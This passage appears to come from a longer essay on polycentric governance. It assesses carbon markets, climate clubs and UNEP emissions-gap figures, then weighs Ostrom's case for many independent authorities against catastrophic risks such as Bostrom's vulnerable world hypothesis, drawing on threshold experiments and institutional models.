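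When countries set their own targets, they can also meet them without reducing emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises the latest Emissions Gap Report from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Under current policies, only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their unconditional targets for 2030: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India is likely to meet its target even as its total emissions rise, because the target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy.

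Many other international institutions affect emissions. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed to protect the ozone layer, also restricts gases that warm the planet. Trade rules limit what a country may do about imports made with coal power, and development banks decide which power stations to finance. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor called this arrangement a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one subject with no overall hierarchy.

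Keohane and Victor thought such a structure arises because governments have different interests and don't know which policies will work. Those that want to cooperate on one part of the problem create an institution for it without waiting for agreement on the rest. This makes the arrangement easier to adapt, but institutions can also work against one another, and governments can choose whichever has the weakest requirements.

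The later history of HFC-23 shows how one institution can correct another's mistake. In 2013 the EU stopped accepting credits from these factories in its carbon market. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that factories must destroy the gas as far as practicable. These corrections didn't require a world government, but they came years after the payments began, when the factories had already collected billions of euros.

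### What two carbon markets achieved

A carbon market limits a group of polluters' total emissions. Each polluter must hold an allowance for every tonne it emits, and one that can cut its emissions cheaply can sell its spare allowances. In 2009, ten states in the northeastern United States opened a market for power stations called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. They planned to reduce emissions by 10 per cent by 2018. By 2016, the organisation that runs the market reported a fall of more than 45 per cent since 2005.

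Much of that fall came before the market opened or had other causes, including a recession and cheaper natural gas. Murray and Maniloff (2015), in *Why have greenhouse emissions in RGGI states declined?*, used a statistical model to separate these causes. They estimated that emissions would have been 24 per cent higher without the market, which means the market cut them by about 19 per cent. By their estimate, the market accounted for about half of the region's reduction after 2009.

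Maguire and Munasib (2019), in *Cap and Trade and CO2 Emissions*, by contrast, found no effect on total emissions from electricity, although emissions from coal power fell by an annual average of 44 per cent. They compared the northeast's emissions up to 2015 with those of a group of other states, weighted so that together they resembled the northeast before 2009.

The two pairs of researchers used different methods and periods, so they could disagree without either having made an error. But other facts count against the higher estimate. Until 2014 the states' limit was above what their power stations emitted, and for most of that time allowances sold for the minimum price of about $2. It is hard to see how such a low price could have cut emissions by almost a fifth in three years, although the states also spent auction money on saving energy. As Maguire and Munasib point out, these states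 had been switching to gas faster than the rest of the country and may have joined because they expected cuts to be cheap.

Some of the reduction was also offset by higher emissions outside the region, an effect called leakage. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal plants inside the region produced less electricity while gas plants in surrounding areas produced more. An earlier working paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015), estimated that leakage offset about a quarter of the apparent cuts.

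Total emissions still fell because the northeastern states' neighbours happened to supply cleaner replacement electricity. The damage from leakage depends on what replaces the restricted activity. Suppose a coal plant that emits 100 tonnes closes and a gas plant across the border makes the same amount of electricity. Gas emits about half as much greenhouse gas as coal, so the region records a cut of 100 tonnes, but total emissions fall by only about 50. If another coal plant had replaced the first, total emissions would not have fallen.

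The European Union's market is much larger, and initially covered about half of the EU's carbon emissions. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimated that it cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than 1 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions over those years. The market achieved this with low carbon prices, but the whole world now emits about as much in a week.

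The European market also had a legal system behind it, as the groundwater agreements near Los Angeles did. EU law binds the member states, and the European Commission can take a government that breaks it to court. The market is good evidence that a group of countries can act before the rest of the world does, but weaker evidence that they can do so without an authority above them.

### Cities, companies and the American withdrawals

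City governments have a mixed record of meeting their climate targets. In *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation* (2020), Angel Hsu and colleagues compared targets with reported emissions in 1,066 European cities and found about 60 per cent on course to meet their 2020 targets. These cities had volunteered to take part and supplied their own figures. A city's emissions also fall when the national electricity supply becomes cleaner, even if the city government has done nothing. Ostrom had already noted that researchers found reasons to doubt some local claims of success.

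Companies face less scrutiny. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for 2020. About 9 per cent reported failure, and another 31 per cent stopped reporting on the target. The companies that missed their targets attracted little attention from the press or investors. Ostrom's argument depends on others noticing who keeps a promise, and few did here. In the compliance condition, both p and the loss of reputation were small.

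States can do more than cities because they regulate power companies and write building codes. California passed a law in 2006 to bring its emissions back to the 1990 level by 2020, and by its own count it met that target four years early. Unlike most members of voluntary city networks, California had an economy the size of a large country's and an agency with power to enforce the rules.

The United States has provided the hardest test of whether smaller units can compensate when a national government stops trying to cut emissions. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. After President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, a group of states formed an alliance to pursue the American target, and many cities and companies made similar promises.

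They have not filled the gap. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country, because people used more electricity and coal power recovered. One year may not be representative, and emissions might have risen further without the states' efforts. But those efforts are likely to fall short because the states most willing to act often have the least left to cut. Maguire and Munasib calculate that, after 2009, the northeastern market's region produced only about 4 per cent of the country's emissions from electricity.

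National governments can also stop smaller ones from acting. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel California's permission to set stricter standards for cars than the federal ones. The vote violated Ostrom's seventh design principle, which requires outside governments to respect users' right to make their own rules.

### World emissions and the gap

Global greenhouse gas emissions are still at or near their highest level. In 2025 they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of UNEP's summary. The table compares the cuts countries have promised with those needed, all relative to 2025.

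| Change in world emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | −18% | −45% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| If countries fully carry out their latest pledges | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |

Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully meeting the pledges would lead to about 2.6°C. Mail & Guardian reports that the gap between pledges and policies has narrowed, but mainly because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations, which does not lower emissions.

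There has also been some progress. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8 per cent a year after that. Over ten years, that is the difference between a rise of 18 per cent and one of about 8 per cent.

Projected warming, however, rose between the last two reports. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, lower than the 2026 figure. The projection rose partly because of the American withdrawal and partly because researchers revised past emissions upwards.

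Delay is also harmful, as Ostrom recognised when she criticised waiting for a treaty. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. Slow learning in a polycentric system does the same harm. Towns and countries may need several years to find out that a policy has failed, and the carbon dioxide they release in the meantime stays in the air.

### Better policy or cheaper technology?

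The slower growth in emissions does not by itself show that Ostrom's approach works, because clean technology also became cheaper, and even a government unconcerned about the climate would have had reason to buy it. Since 2015, global renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP expected, and solar capacity seven times as fast.

Evaluations of particular policies give the best indication of what governments achieved, and UNEP's latest report draws on more than 220 of them. According to Mail & Guardian, electricity-sector policies reduced emissions by an average of 9 per cent from what they would otherwise have been, and carbon taxes and markets reduced them by 5 to 13 per cent. These reductions are worthwhile, but they apply only where such policies exist, so they cannot simply be subtracted from global emissions.

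The American electricity industry has changed a great deal for reasons other than climate policy. Coal produced more than half of the country's electricity in the 1990s but only 30 per cent by 2016. New drilling methods had opened up large supplies of gas, and Maguire and Munasib report that the price power companies paid for it fell by 68 per cent in real terms between 2008 and 2016. Acadia Center, which supports the northeastern carbon market, found in *RGGI speeds declines in power plant emissions and spurs economic growth* that power-plant emissions in nine member states fell by nearly 50 per cent between 2008 and 2021. That was only about 10 per cent more than in states without a consistent carbon price, so most of the decline would probably have happened without the market.

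Solar power is harder to classify because policy helped make it cheap. From 2000 Germany guaranteed generous prices to people who generated solar electricity, which gave manufacturers a large and dependable market. Chinese firms, with help from their own governments, then built enormous factories and drove down the price of panels. Germany paid heavily for early solar power, and countries that had paid nothing could later buy the same panels at a fraction of the cost.

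This supports Ostrom's view that one country's experiment can help everyone, and that governments can start one without waiting for a treaty. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a later defence of her position, lists competition between decision makers as another advantage of a polycentric system. Competition between manufacturers and between governments certainly helped make solar panels cheaper. But the benefits spread mainly through trade. A family that buys a cheap panel does not need to trust that anyone abroad will cut emissions, and the seller does not need to check whether the family's government has kept its pledge. The success of solar power is therefore much better evidence for experimentation than for the trust and mutual monitoring at the centre of Ostrom's theory.

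Cheap technology also has limits. It makes a clean power station the better purchase when a country needs a new one, but it doesn't compensate the owner of a working coal plant for closing it early. World use of coal, oil and gas is still growing, though more slowly than before. In the town's heating decision, falling prices mean that more emissions cuts pay for themselves, but the rest still depend on collective action.

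### Climate clubs and trade penalties

The economist William Nordhaus thought those remaining cuts required a penalty. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he argued that voluntary climate agreements fail because countries can enjoy the benefits without joining. He proposed that a club of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his economic model, agreements without penalties achieved very little, but modest tariffs could sustain a large club that made deep cuts.

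A tariff supplies the sanction that the Paris Agreement lacks. Suppose a country saves 10 by refusing to cut its emissions and sells goods worth 400 to club members. If the club imposes a 3 per cent tariff and the country's exporters bear all of it, the country loses 12 by staying out, so it does better to join. The club also restores a version of Ostrom's first design principle, clear boundaries, which Stern thought could not apply to a global commons. Members can deny outsiders tariff-free access to their markets, even though they cannot exclude them from the benefits of a stable climate.

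Members must still be willing to impose the tariff. Nordhaus pointed out that this is less of a sacrifice than it seems, because a large economy can gain from a small tariff if foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there. But his model leaves out much of what makes trade conflicts dangerous. The targeted country may retaliate, and a penalty that would persuade a small exporter may have little effect on the United States or China. Poor countries could also lose sales because of emissions that are small by rich countries' standards. The original members also have to agree on a carbon price before any club exists, which is itself a collective action problem.

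The European Union has introduced a narrower measure. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement and certain other goods have owed a charge for the emissions from producing them. The charge is based on the price in the European carbon market, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Its main purpose is to prevent leakage, since a European steelmaker gains less by moving abroad if imported steel faces the same carbon charges as steel made in Europe.

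Europe's carbon charge on imports is a weaker reason to adopt a climate policy than Nordhaus's penalty, because a country that exports little steel or cement to Europe pays almost nothing, however much coal it burns at home. A producer can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers its bill but not its emissions. Countries that sell Europe a lot of these goods have a financial reason to charge for carbon themselves, because the money then goes to their own treasuries. Türkiye, one such exporter, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. Europe's charge is too new for anyone to know how much it will reduce emissions.

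Independent governments can create a climate club or a border charge without a world government, so Ostrom and Nordhaus could both accept a system with many centres of decision-making. They differ on how much trust, local benefits and reputation can achieve before someone has to penalise those who refuse to cooperate.

### Conflict over costs inside countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger questioned the diagnosis, shared by Ostrom and Nordhaus, that climate policy is a free-rider problem. They argued that researchers had accepted it without much evidence that governments behave as the theory predicts. If worry about free riders were the main obstacle, governments should hold back when others do nothing and act when a treaty protects them from being exploited. Aklin and Mildenberger found that governments had adopted climate policies regardless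 of what other countries did and whether such a treaty existed.

They thought conflict within countries explained the pattern at least as well. A climate policy creates winners and losers at home. Coal companies and their workers may lose a great deal, while the makers of wind turbines gain, and a country's policy depends on which side has more political power.

American policy fits this explanation better than simple free riding does. The country left and rejoined the Paris Agreement as the presidency changed parties, although other countries' behaviour had changed much less. Most other large economies stayed in the agreement when it left. Mail & Guardian reports that all G20 members except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States have submitted plans with targets for 2035. But Mexico was the only G20 member to strengthen its 2030 target in its latest plan, and weak promises from almost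 everybody are what one would expect if governments were free riding.

The finding that governments act regardless of one another is also consistent with the free-rider theory. A government that ignores other countries' cuts and makes few of its own is behaving like the selfish herder on the shared meadow. Governments that adopt costly policies without a treaty are harder to explain with the simple version of the theory, though cleaner air, new industries or voters who care about the climate could make such policies worthwhile to them.

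Free riding can also affect the conflict at home. When a country closes a coal mine, the miners bear much of the cost, while most of the people who benefit live abroad or have not been born yet, so they cannot vote there. Supporters of closure may lose so often partly because many of the benefits go abroad, which weakens their case with voters.

If the main obstacle is opposition from people who lose from climate policy at home, governments may achieve more by paying for miners' pensions and new jobs than by negotiating another round of pledges. Subsidies for clean industries can create firms and workers with a reason to defend climate policy later. A trade penalty could increase either support or opposition. Steelmakers who face Europe's carbon border charge may press their own government for a carbon price so that the revenue stays at home, or voters may reward politicians for resisting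 foreign pressure.

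## Which risks can many separate authorities handle, and which can they not?

The harm one uncooperative actor can do depends on how contributions to a shared benefit combine. A country that keeps its coal mines open makes the climate slightly worse but does not cancel other countries' emissions cuts. With polio, one country can undo everyone else's work by letting the virus circulate, because it can spread from there to places that had got rid of it.

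### How contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under one, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the other, only the largest contribution counts. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorted global public goods in the same way, and the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples:

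- *Aggregate-effort goods* depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. A stable climate is one, and a country as small as Monaco hardly affects it.
- *Weakest-link goods* depend on the actor who contributes least. Polio will be eradicated only when every country has stopped its spread.
- *Single-best-effort goods* need only one capable contributor. If one country builds a system that can deflect an asteroid, it protects all the others.

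Suppose that ten countries can each contribute 10 units of effort. The table shows how much of the full benefit the world gets.

| | Aggregate effort | Weakest link | Single best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten contribute fully | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine contribute fully, one contributes half | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Nine contribute fully, one contributes nothing | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| One contributes fully, nine contribute nothing | 10% | 0% | 100% |

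A single holdout costs the world a tenth of an aggregate-effort good but all of a weakest-link good. The holdout's own incentives, however, run the other way. Suppose that the full benefit is worth 10 to each country and that contributing costs a country 4. If the other nine contribute, the tenth country ends up with the following:

| | It contributes | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | 6 | 9 |
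| Weakest link | 6 | 0 |
| Single best effort | 6 | 10 |

With an aggregate-effort good, a country gains by free riding. With a weakest-link good, a country that holds back loses the benefit too, so it has good reason to contribute if it expects the others to. With a single-best-effort good, each capable country would rather let another provide it. Hirshleifer therefore predicted that undersupply would be mildest for weakest-link goods and worst for single-best-effort goods. He thought this might explain why people are often unusually unselfish in a disaster, when the whole community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction with players who contributed one after another, and the results strongly supported it.

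Real countries differ more than the ten in the example. A country at war may be unable to run a vaccination campaign, and a poor country might face a cost of 12 instead of 4. The other nine would then gain by paying most of the bill, since each loses 10 if the campaign fails. Weakest-link goods therefore give rich countries a selfish reason to help fragile ones. Rich countries can send money without a world government, but the fragile country has to let the vaccinators in.

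A treaty can also change incentives. The Montreal Protocol protects an aggregate-effort good, the ozone layer, but Barrett pointed out that once enough countries had joined, it restricted trade with those that stayed out. Kyoto set targets for 38 rich countries, so more than 150 others could free ride. Anomaly thought this comparison incomplete, because the chemicals that damage ozone had fairly cheap substitutes while fossil fuels did not.

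Preventing a catastrophe often requires restraint, which Barrett treats in a separate chapter. If ten countries must all refrain from a dangerous experiment, the outcome follows the weakest-link rule, but a country may no longer have an incentive to do its part when the others do theirs. Suppose the experiment would earn one country 5 and has a 10 per cent chance of destroying something worth 10 to each of the ten. That country expects to lose only 1, so it goes ahead and gains 4 on average. The ten together expect to lose 10, which leaves the world 5 worse off. As with the climate, a country can gain by leaving restraint to others, and as with polio eradication, a single country can undo the efforts of the rest.

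### Why separate mistakes can be safer

Ostrom's case for many authorities rested partly on the likelihood of error. Ostrom (1999) divided a commons situation into seven parts that rules can change, such as who may take part and what they may do. Even five possible rules for each part give 78,125 combinations (printed as 75,525 in her text). No analyst can work through them all for every fishery, so she regarded every policy as an experiment.

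A central authority usually tries a new policy everywhere at once. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Ostrom imagined a coast with several inshore fisheries, where any policy change has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates the coast, one change in ten fails along all of it. If three independent authorities share the coast, each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only one time in a thousand. (Ostrom gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities.) In their 1999 article, Ostrom and colleagues made the general point that parallel regimes make disaster for a whole region far less likely, though they do not make error less likely for any one resource.

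The same calculation for ten places, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, gives these results:

| | One authority for all ten places | Ten independent authorities |
|---|---|---|
| No place fails | 95% | 60% |
| Some places fail, but not all | 0% | 40% |
| All ten places fail | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Average number of places that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, as many places fail under separate authorities as under a single one, but the failures are spread out, so some places are nearly always still working. People there can help the others and show them which rules succeeded. This is a large advantage for fisheries, since a village can recover from one bad season more easily if the next village still has fish.

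### When one failure is enough

The 40 per cent in that table is harmless only if each failure stays where it happens. If ten countries each regulate laboratories that handle a dangerous virus, and an escape from any of them would start a pandemic, the world has a 40 per cent chance of disaster instead of 5 per cent. To bring the total back to 5 per cent, each country would have to cut its own chance of failure to about 0.5 per cent. Every additional country that permits the work adds to the total risk, so with a hundred countries the figure would be about 0.05 per cent.

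A single authority is not necessarily safe either. If it has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each decade, it has the same 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in a century. It may also be more error-prone than the ten, as the Canadian government was about Newfoundland's cod. In this example, one authority would be safer if its chance of failure stayed below 40 per cent, but that assumes it could take over from the ten.

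Both sets of figures also assume that the authorities fail independently, but they may fail together if they rely on the same faulty science or copy one another's rules. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a shared mistake that makes all ten fail, and that separate local mistakes bring each authority's total chance of failure to 5 per cent.

| | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
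| Independent failures | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Some shared mistakes | 28% | 2% |
| Identical policies that always fail together | 5% | 5% |

Shared mistakes remove most of the protection Ostrom described. A 2 per cent chance of disaster everywhere is about 200 billion times the chance if failures were independent. This creates a tension within the theory, because polycentric systems are supposed to learn by copying, which can also spread mistakes. If fifty towns all adopt the same rule before anyone knows its long-term effects, they are running one experiment instead of fifty. But when one failure anywhere is enough to cause disaster, diversity offers little protection, and it may be best for everyone to copy the strictest known safety rule.

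Ostrom saw part of this problem and limited her argument to resources that are "relatively separable". She also observed that trial and error gives slow feedback when human actions take a long time to affect the environment.

Ostrom wanted larger bodies alongside small ones, and these can help when many small ones fail at once. In Maine, groups of lobster fishermen known as harbor gangs decide who may fish from each harbour and defend their territories, sometimes by destroying intruders' traps. State law protects egg-bearing females and sets size limits. In the late 1920s, lobster stocks were very low and many harbours were struggling to enforce the rules. The state backed up local enforcement, partly by threatening to close the fishery, and stocks rebounded within about ten years. The state's success depended on there being enough lobsters left for stocks to recover, and on its power to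 close the fishery.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered dangers that leave no such opportunity. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

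Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them greatly. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regarded it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

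He distinguished four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Bostrom's label | Imagined example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Individuals or small groups who want to destroy |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | A nuclear power can destroy its rival's weapons without suffering retaliation | A powerful state that fears its rival will strike first |
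| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Emissions on today's scale warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | A great many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the Earth into another kind of matter | Researchers who believe the experiment is safe |

The contrast between easy nuclear weapons and worse global warming matters most for polycentric governance. Warming becomes a disaster only because a large share of the population does something harmful, so persuading half of them to stop makes a real difference. One person with an extremely destructive weapon may be enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He estimated that halving the number of people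 with such motives might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Ostrom's graduated sanctions do little to deter someone who does not care what happens to him afterwards. A small fine for a first offence works when the community survives the offence and the offender wants to remain a member. In the compliance condition, neither the sanction S nor the value of future cooperation V would deter such a person. The authorities would have to notice his preparations and stop him before he acts.

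Ordinary incentives also create difficulties. Bostrom imagined an action that saves each person a small fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thought a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Making people more altruistic would help only if their new scruples happened to just outweigh the temptation.

Hidden accidents can happen even when nobody intends harm or is tempted to take a risk. Before the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation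 was correct. If ten laboratories separately assess an experiment that would be disastrous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is again a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

### The case for global governance and the replies

Bostrom concluded that a general ability to survive such inventions requires two things that the world lacks. The first is extremely effective preventive policing within each state. The second is governance between states that is strong enough to solve the most serious commons problems, even when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it. Policing alone would not be enough, because a government that can watch all its citizens may still choose to launch a first strike or keep burning coal.

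Preventive policing is a weakest-link good. If a small group anywhere can build a civilisation-destroying weapon, a state that polices its territory badly exposes all the others. The others would have reason to help it, as with polio eradication, but also to coerce it if it refused. Even a danger caused by private individuals can therefore raise the problem of authority over states.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted the premise that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warned about the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Nobody has yet invented a technology that destroys civilization by default (a "black ball"), although Bostrom attributes this to luck. Survival so far cannot settle the matter, because nobody would be around to study the outcome if civilization had been destroyed.

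The remedy is also dangerous. Under the intensive surveillance Bostrom describes, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that computers monitor continuously. A government with that power could use it against its opponents, and if it ruled the whole world, no other government could shelter them. Bostrom acknowledged serious potential downsides but said almost nothing about them, because he wanted to work out only what followed from the hypothesis. His argument therefore gives a reason for stronger global governance but doesn't show that this reason outweighs the risk of tyranny. Whether it does depends on how likely black balls are, how well a world authority would detect them, and whether people could remove that authority if it went wrong.

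Bostrom specifies what global governance must be able to do, but this leaves open whether a single government must do it. Closer to Ostrom's position, several states with overlapping inspections might meet the requirement for some dangers. Bostrom accepts that narrower measures can give partial protection. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines, and many separate governments could require this. The difficulty is reliability, because an arrangement that works among most states most of the time is a success for fisheries but could fail fatally for a weapon that anyone can make.

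### Slow damage with a sudden threshold

These differences suggest distinguishing accumulative risks, which grow as many smaller harms add up or interact over time, from decisive risks, in which one abrupt event can do the damage with little or no chance to correct the error. Polycentric governance looks better suited to accumulative risks, because people can notice the early harms and respond. But early harms are not always visible. In one version of Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases build up for years with little noticeable effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. Stern's point that people learn slowly from a single planet is especially serious here, because a country may see no reason to change its policy until it is too late.

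In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested in the laboratory how groups behave when they face a threshold of this kind. They gave each member of six-person groups €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, a fair share being €20 each, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each probability of loss.

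| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average left if nobody pays | Left if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, players who cared only about average earnings were right not to pay. At 90 per cent, paying was clearly better for the group, yet half the groups fell short, most of them narrowly, because each player hoped that others would make up the difference. Unlike governments dealing with climate change, these groups knew exactly how much they needed, how likely the loss was and how many rounds remained.

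In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of ten, whose members could contribute tokens to avoid a shared loss. In one version, the players knew that they needed 150 tokens. In another, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and they learned the exact number only after contributing. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

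A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose that each player loses 15 if the group falls short and that a token costs 1.

- If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have given 149, one more token saves the player 15. He should clearly pay.
- If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. This is worth 0.15 to the player, so he keeps the token. It would be worth 1.5 to the group of ten.
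- If the range is only 145 to 155, one more token reduces the chance by 10 percentage points within that range. This is worth 1.5 to the player, so he has reason to pay as long as the others bring the total close enough.

Fear of a known threshold turns the commons problem into one of coordination, in which each player wants to do their part if the others do. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. In this example, the change occurs when the range is 15 tokens wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths in 2014 and found a similar dividing line in behaviour. Groups often stayed out of danger when the range was narrow but almost always crossed the threshold when it was wide.

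More research may therefore do little for cooperation until it narrows the range of possible thresholds enough. Governments can agree to keep warming below 2°C, but their agreement does not create a tipping point at that temperature, so each can still expect its own extra emissions to make little difference. The players were spending small sums in a laboratory and could not impose sanctions on one another. A treaty with trade penalties might keep countries cooperating even when nobody knows where the threshold is.

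### A model in which local institutions do better

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, built a mathematical model of such sanctions. In it, 100 actors face the danger in groups of four. Unless at least three members of a group each contribute a tenth of what they have, everyone in the group risks losing whatever they have left.

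Each actor follows one of three strategies. Cooperators contribute, defectors do not, and punishers contribute and also pay for an institution that fines defectors. A local institution needs one punisher in a group of four and fines only that group's defectors. The global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 actors and fines every defector. The fine is ten times what a punisher pays towards the institution. Actors tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally try one at random.

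The table shows the average share of groups that avoided the danger by meeting their target.

| Chance of disaster if a group falls short | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At 20 per cent risk, groups would still do better by cooperating. A contributor in a successful group keeps 90 per cent of what he had, while members of a group in which nobody contributes keep 80 per cent on average. But the global institution's success leads to its collapse. Once it has driven out the defectors, punishers are still paying for it with nobody left to fine, so they earn less than ordinary cooperators. Others stop copying them, their number falls below 25, and the fines end. Defectors then spread again. Local institutions survive more easily because even a few punishers can protect some groups. At 50 per cent risk, fear of disaster makes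 most groups cooperate, and the type of institution hardly matters.

Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that many local institutions offer better conditions for cooperation than a single global one. Some of the model's assumptions make this conclusion weaker than it sounds:

- *Each group faces its own disaster.* If one group of four fails, the other 96 actors are unaffected. This suits separate fisheries, but countries that share one atmosphere cannot escape the consequences of one another's failures.
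- *The global institution depends on voluntary payments.* It resembles an international fund more than a Leviathan, which could tax cooperators and defectors alike and so avoid the collapse.
- *Institutions never make mistakes.* Once they have enough money, they fine every defector and no one else, although mistaken punishment did great damage in several of the laboratory experiments.
- *All actors are alike.* No group contains a member as powerful as the United States or China, whom the others might not dare to fine.

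The model therefore gives good reason to doubt voluntary global sanctions, but it does not compare local institutions with a world government or test them against a disaster that all groups share. Its mechanisms also work best in small groups. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the earlier model's designers, still builds institutions from the bottom up, but states that global commons with a sizeable risk of overall failure require a global solution.

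### Which properties of a risk matter

Five properties of a risk are a better guide to whether many separate authorities can handle it than how quickly the harm arrives. Speed is only a rough guide because a slow danger with a hidden threshold can leave people no better prepared than a sudden one, and a few governments may be able to manage a sudden danger if they can see it coming.

| Property | They can probably cope if | They will probably struggle if |
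|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can repair the damage and change the rule | The damage is permanent |
| Warning time | Smaller harms appear early enough for people to respond | The first clear sign is the disaster |
| Number of capable actors | Only a few actors could cause a catastrophe | Thousands could |
| Visibility of violations | Others can see preparations and tell them from lawful activity | Violations look like ordinary work |
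| Whether one failure is enough | Failures stay local | Any single failure harms everyone |

Whether authorities can learn by trial and error depends on how much warning they have and whether the damage can be reversed. The harm from carbon dioxide can be foreseen decades ahead, but the gas is hard to remove from the air, while a computer failure may come without warning and still be easy to repair. Warning helps only if someone can act on it in time, so an agreement that takes ten years to negotiate is of little use against a danger that develops within a year.

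The number of capable actors matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic. If each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent with ten actors and 63 per cent with a thousand. Ten governments can also negotiate with one another and watch for cheating, much as the farmers along a canal do. They cannot watch a thousand private groups this way, so each government would have to police its own territory.

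A large number of actors is less of a problem when their activities are easy to see. A factory that needs rare materials and a huge supply of electricity is easier to find than a small laboratory whose equipment also has innocent uses. If inspectors can detect preparations, they can step in before the harm occurs, and the threat of sanctions can still deter a government that wants to keep its trade and alliances. But if the catastrophe is the first visible sign of a violation, punishment comes too late to undo the harm.

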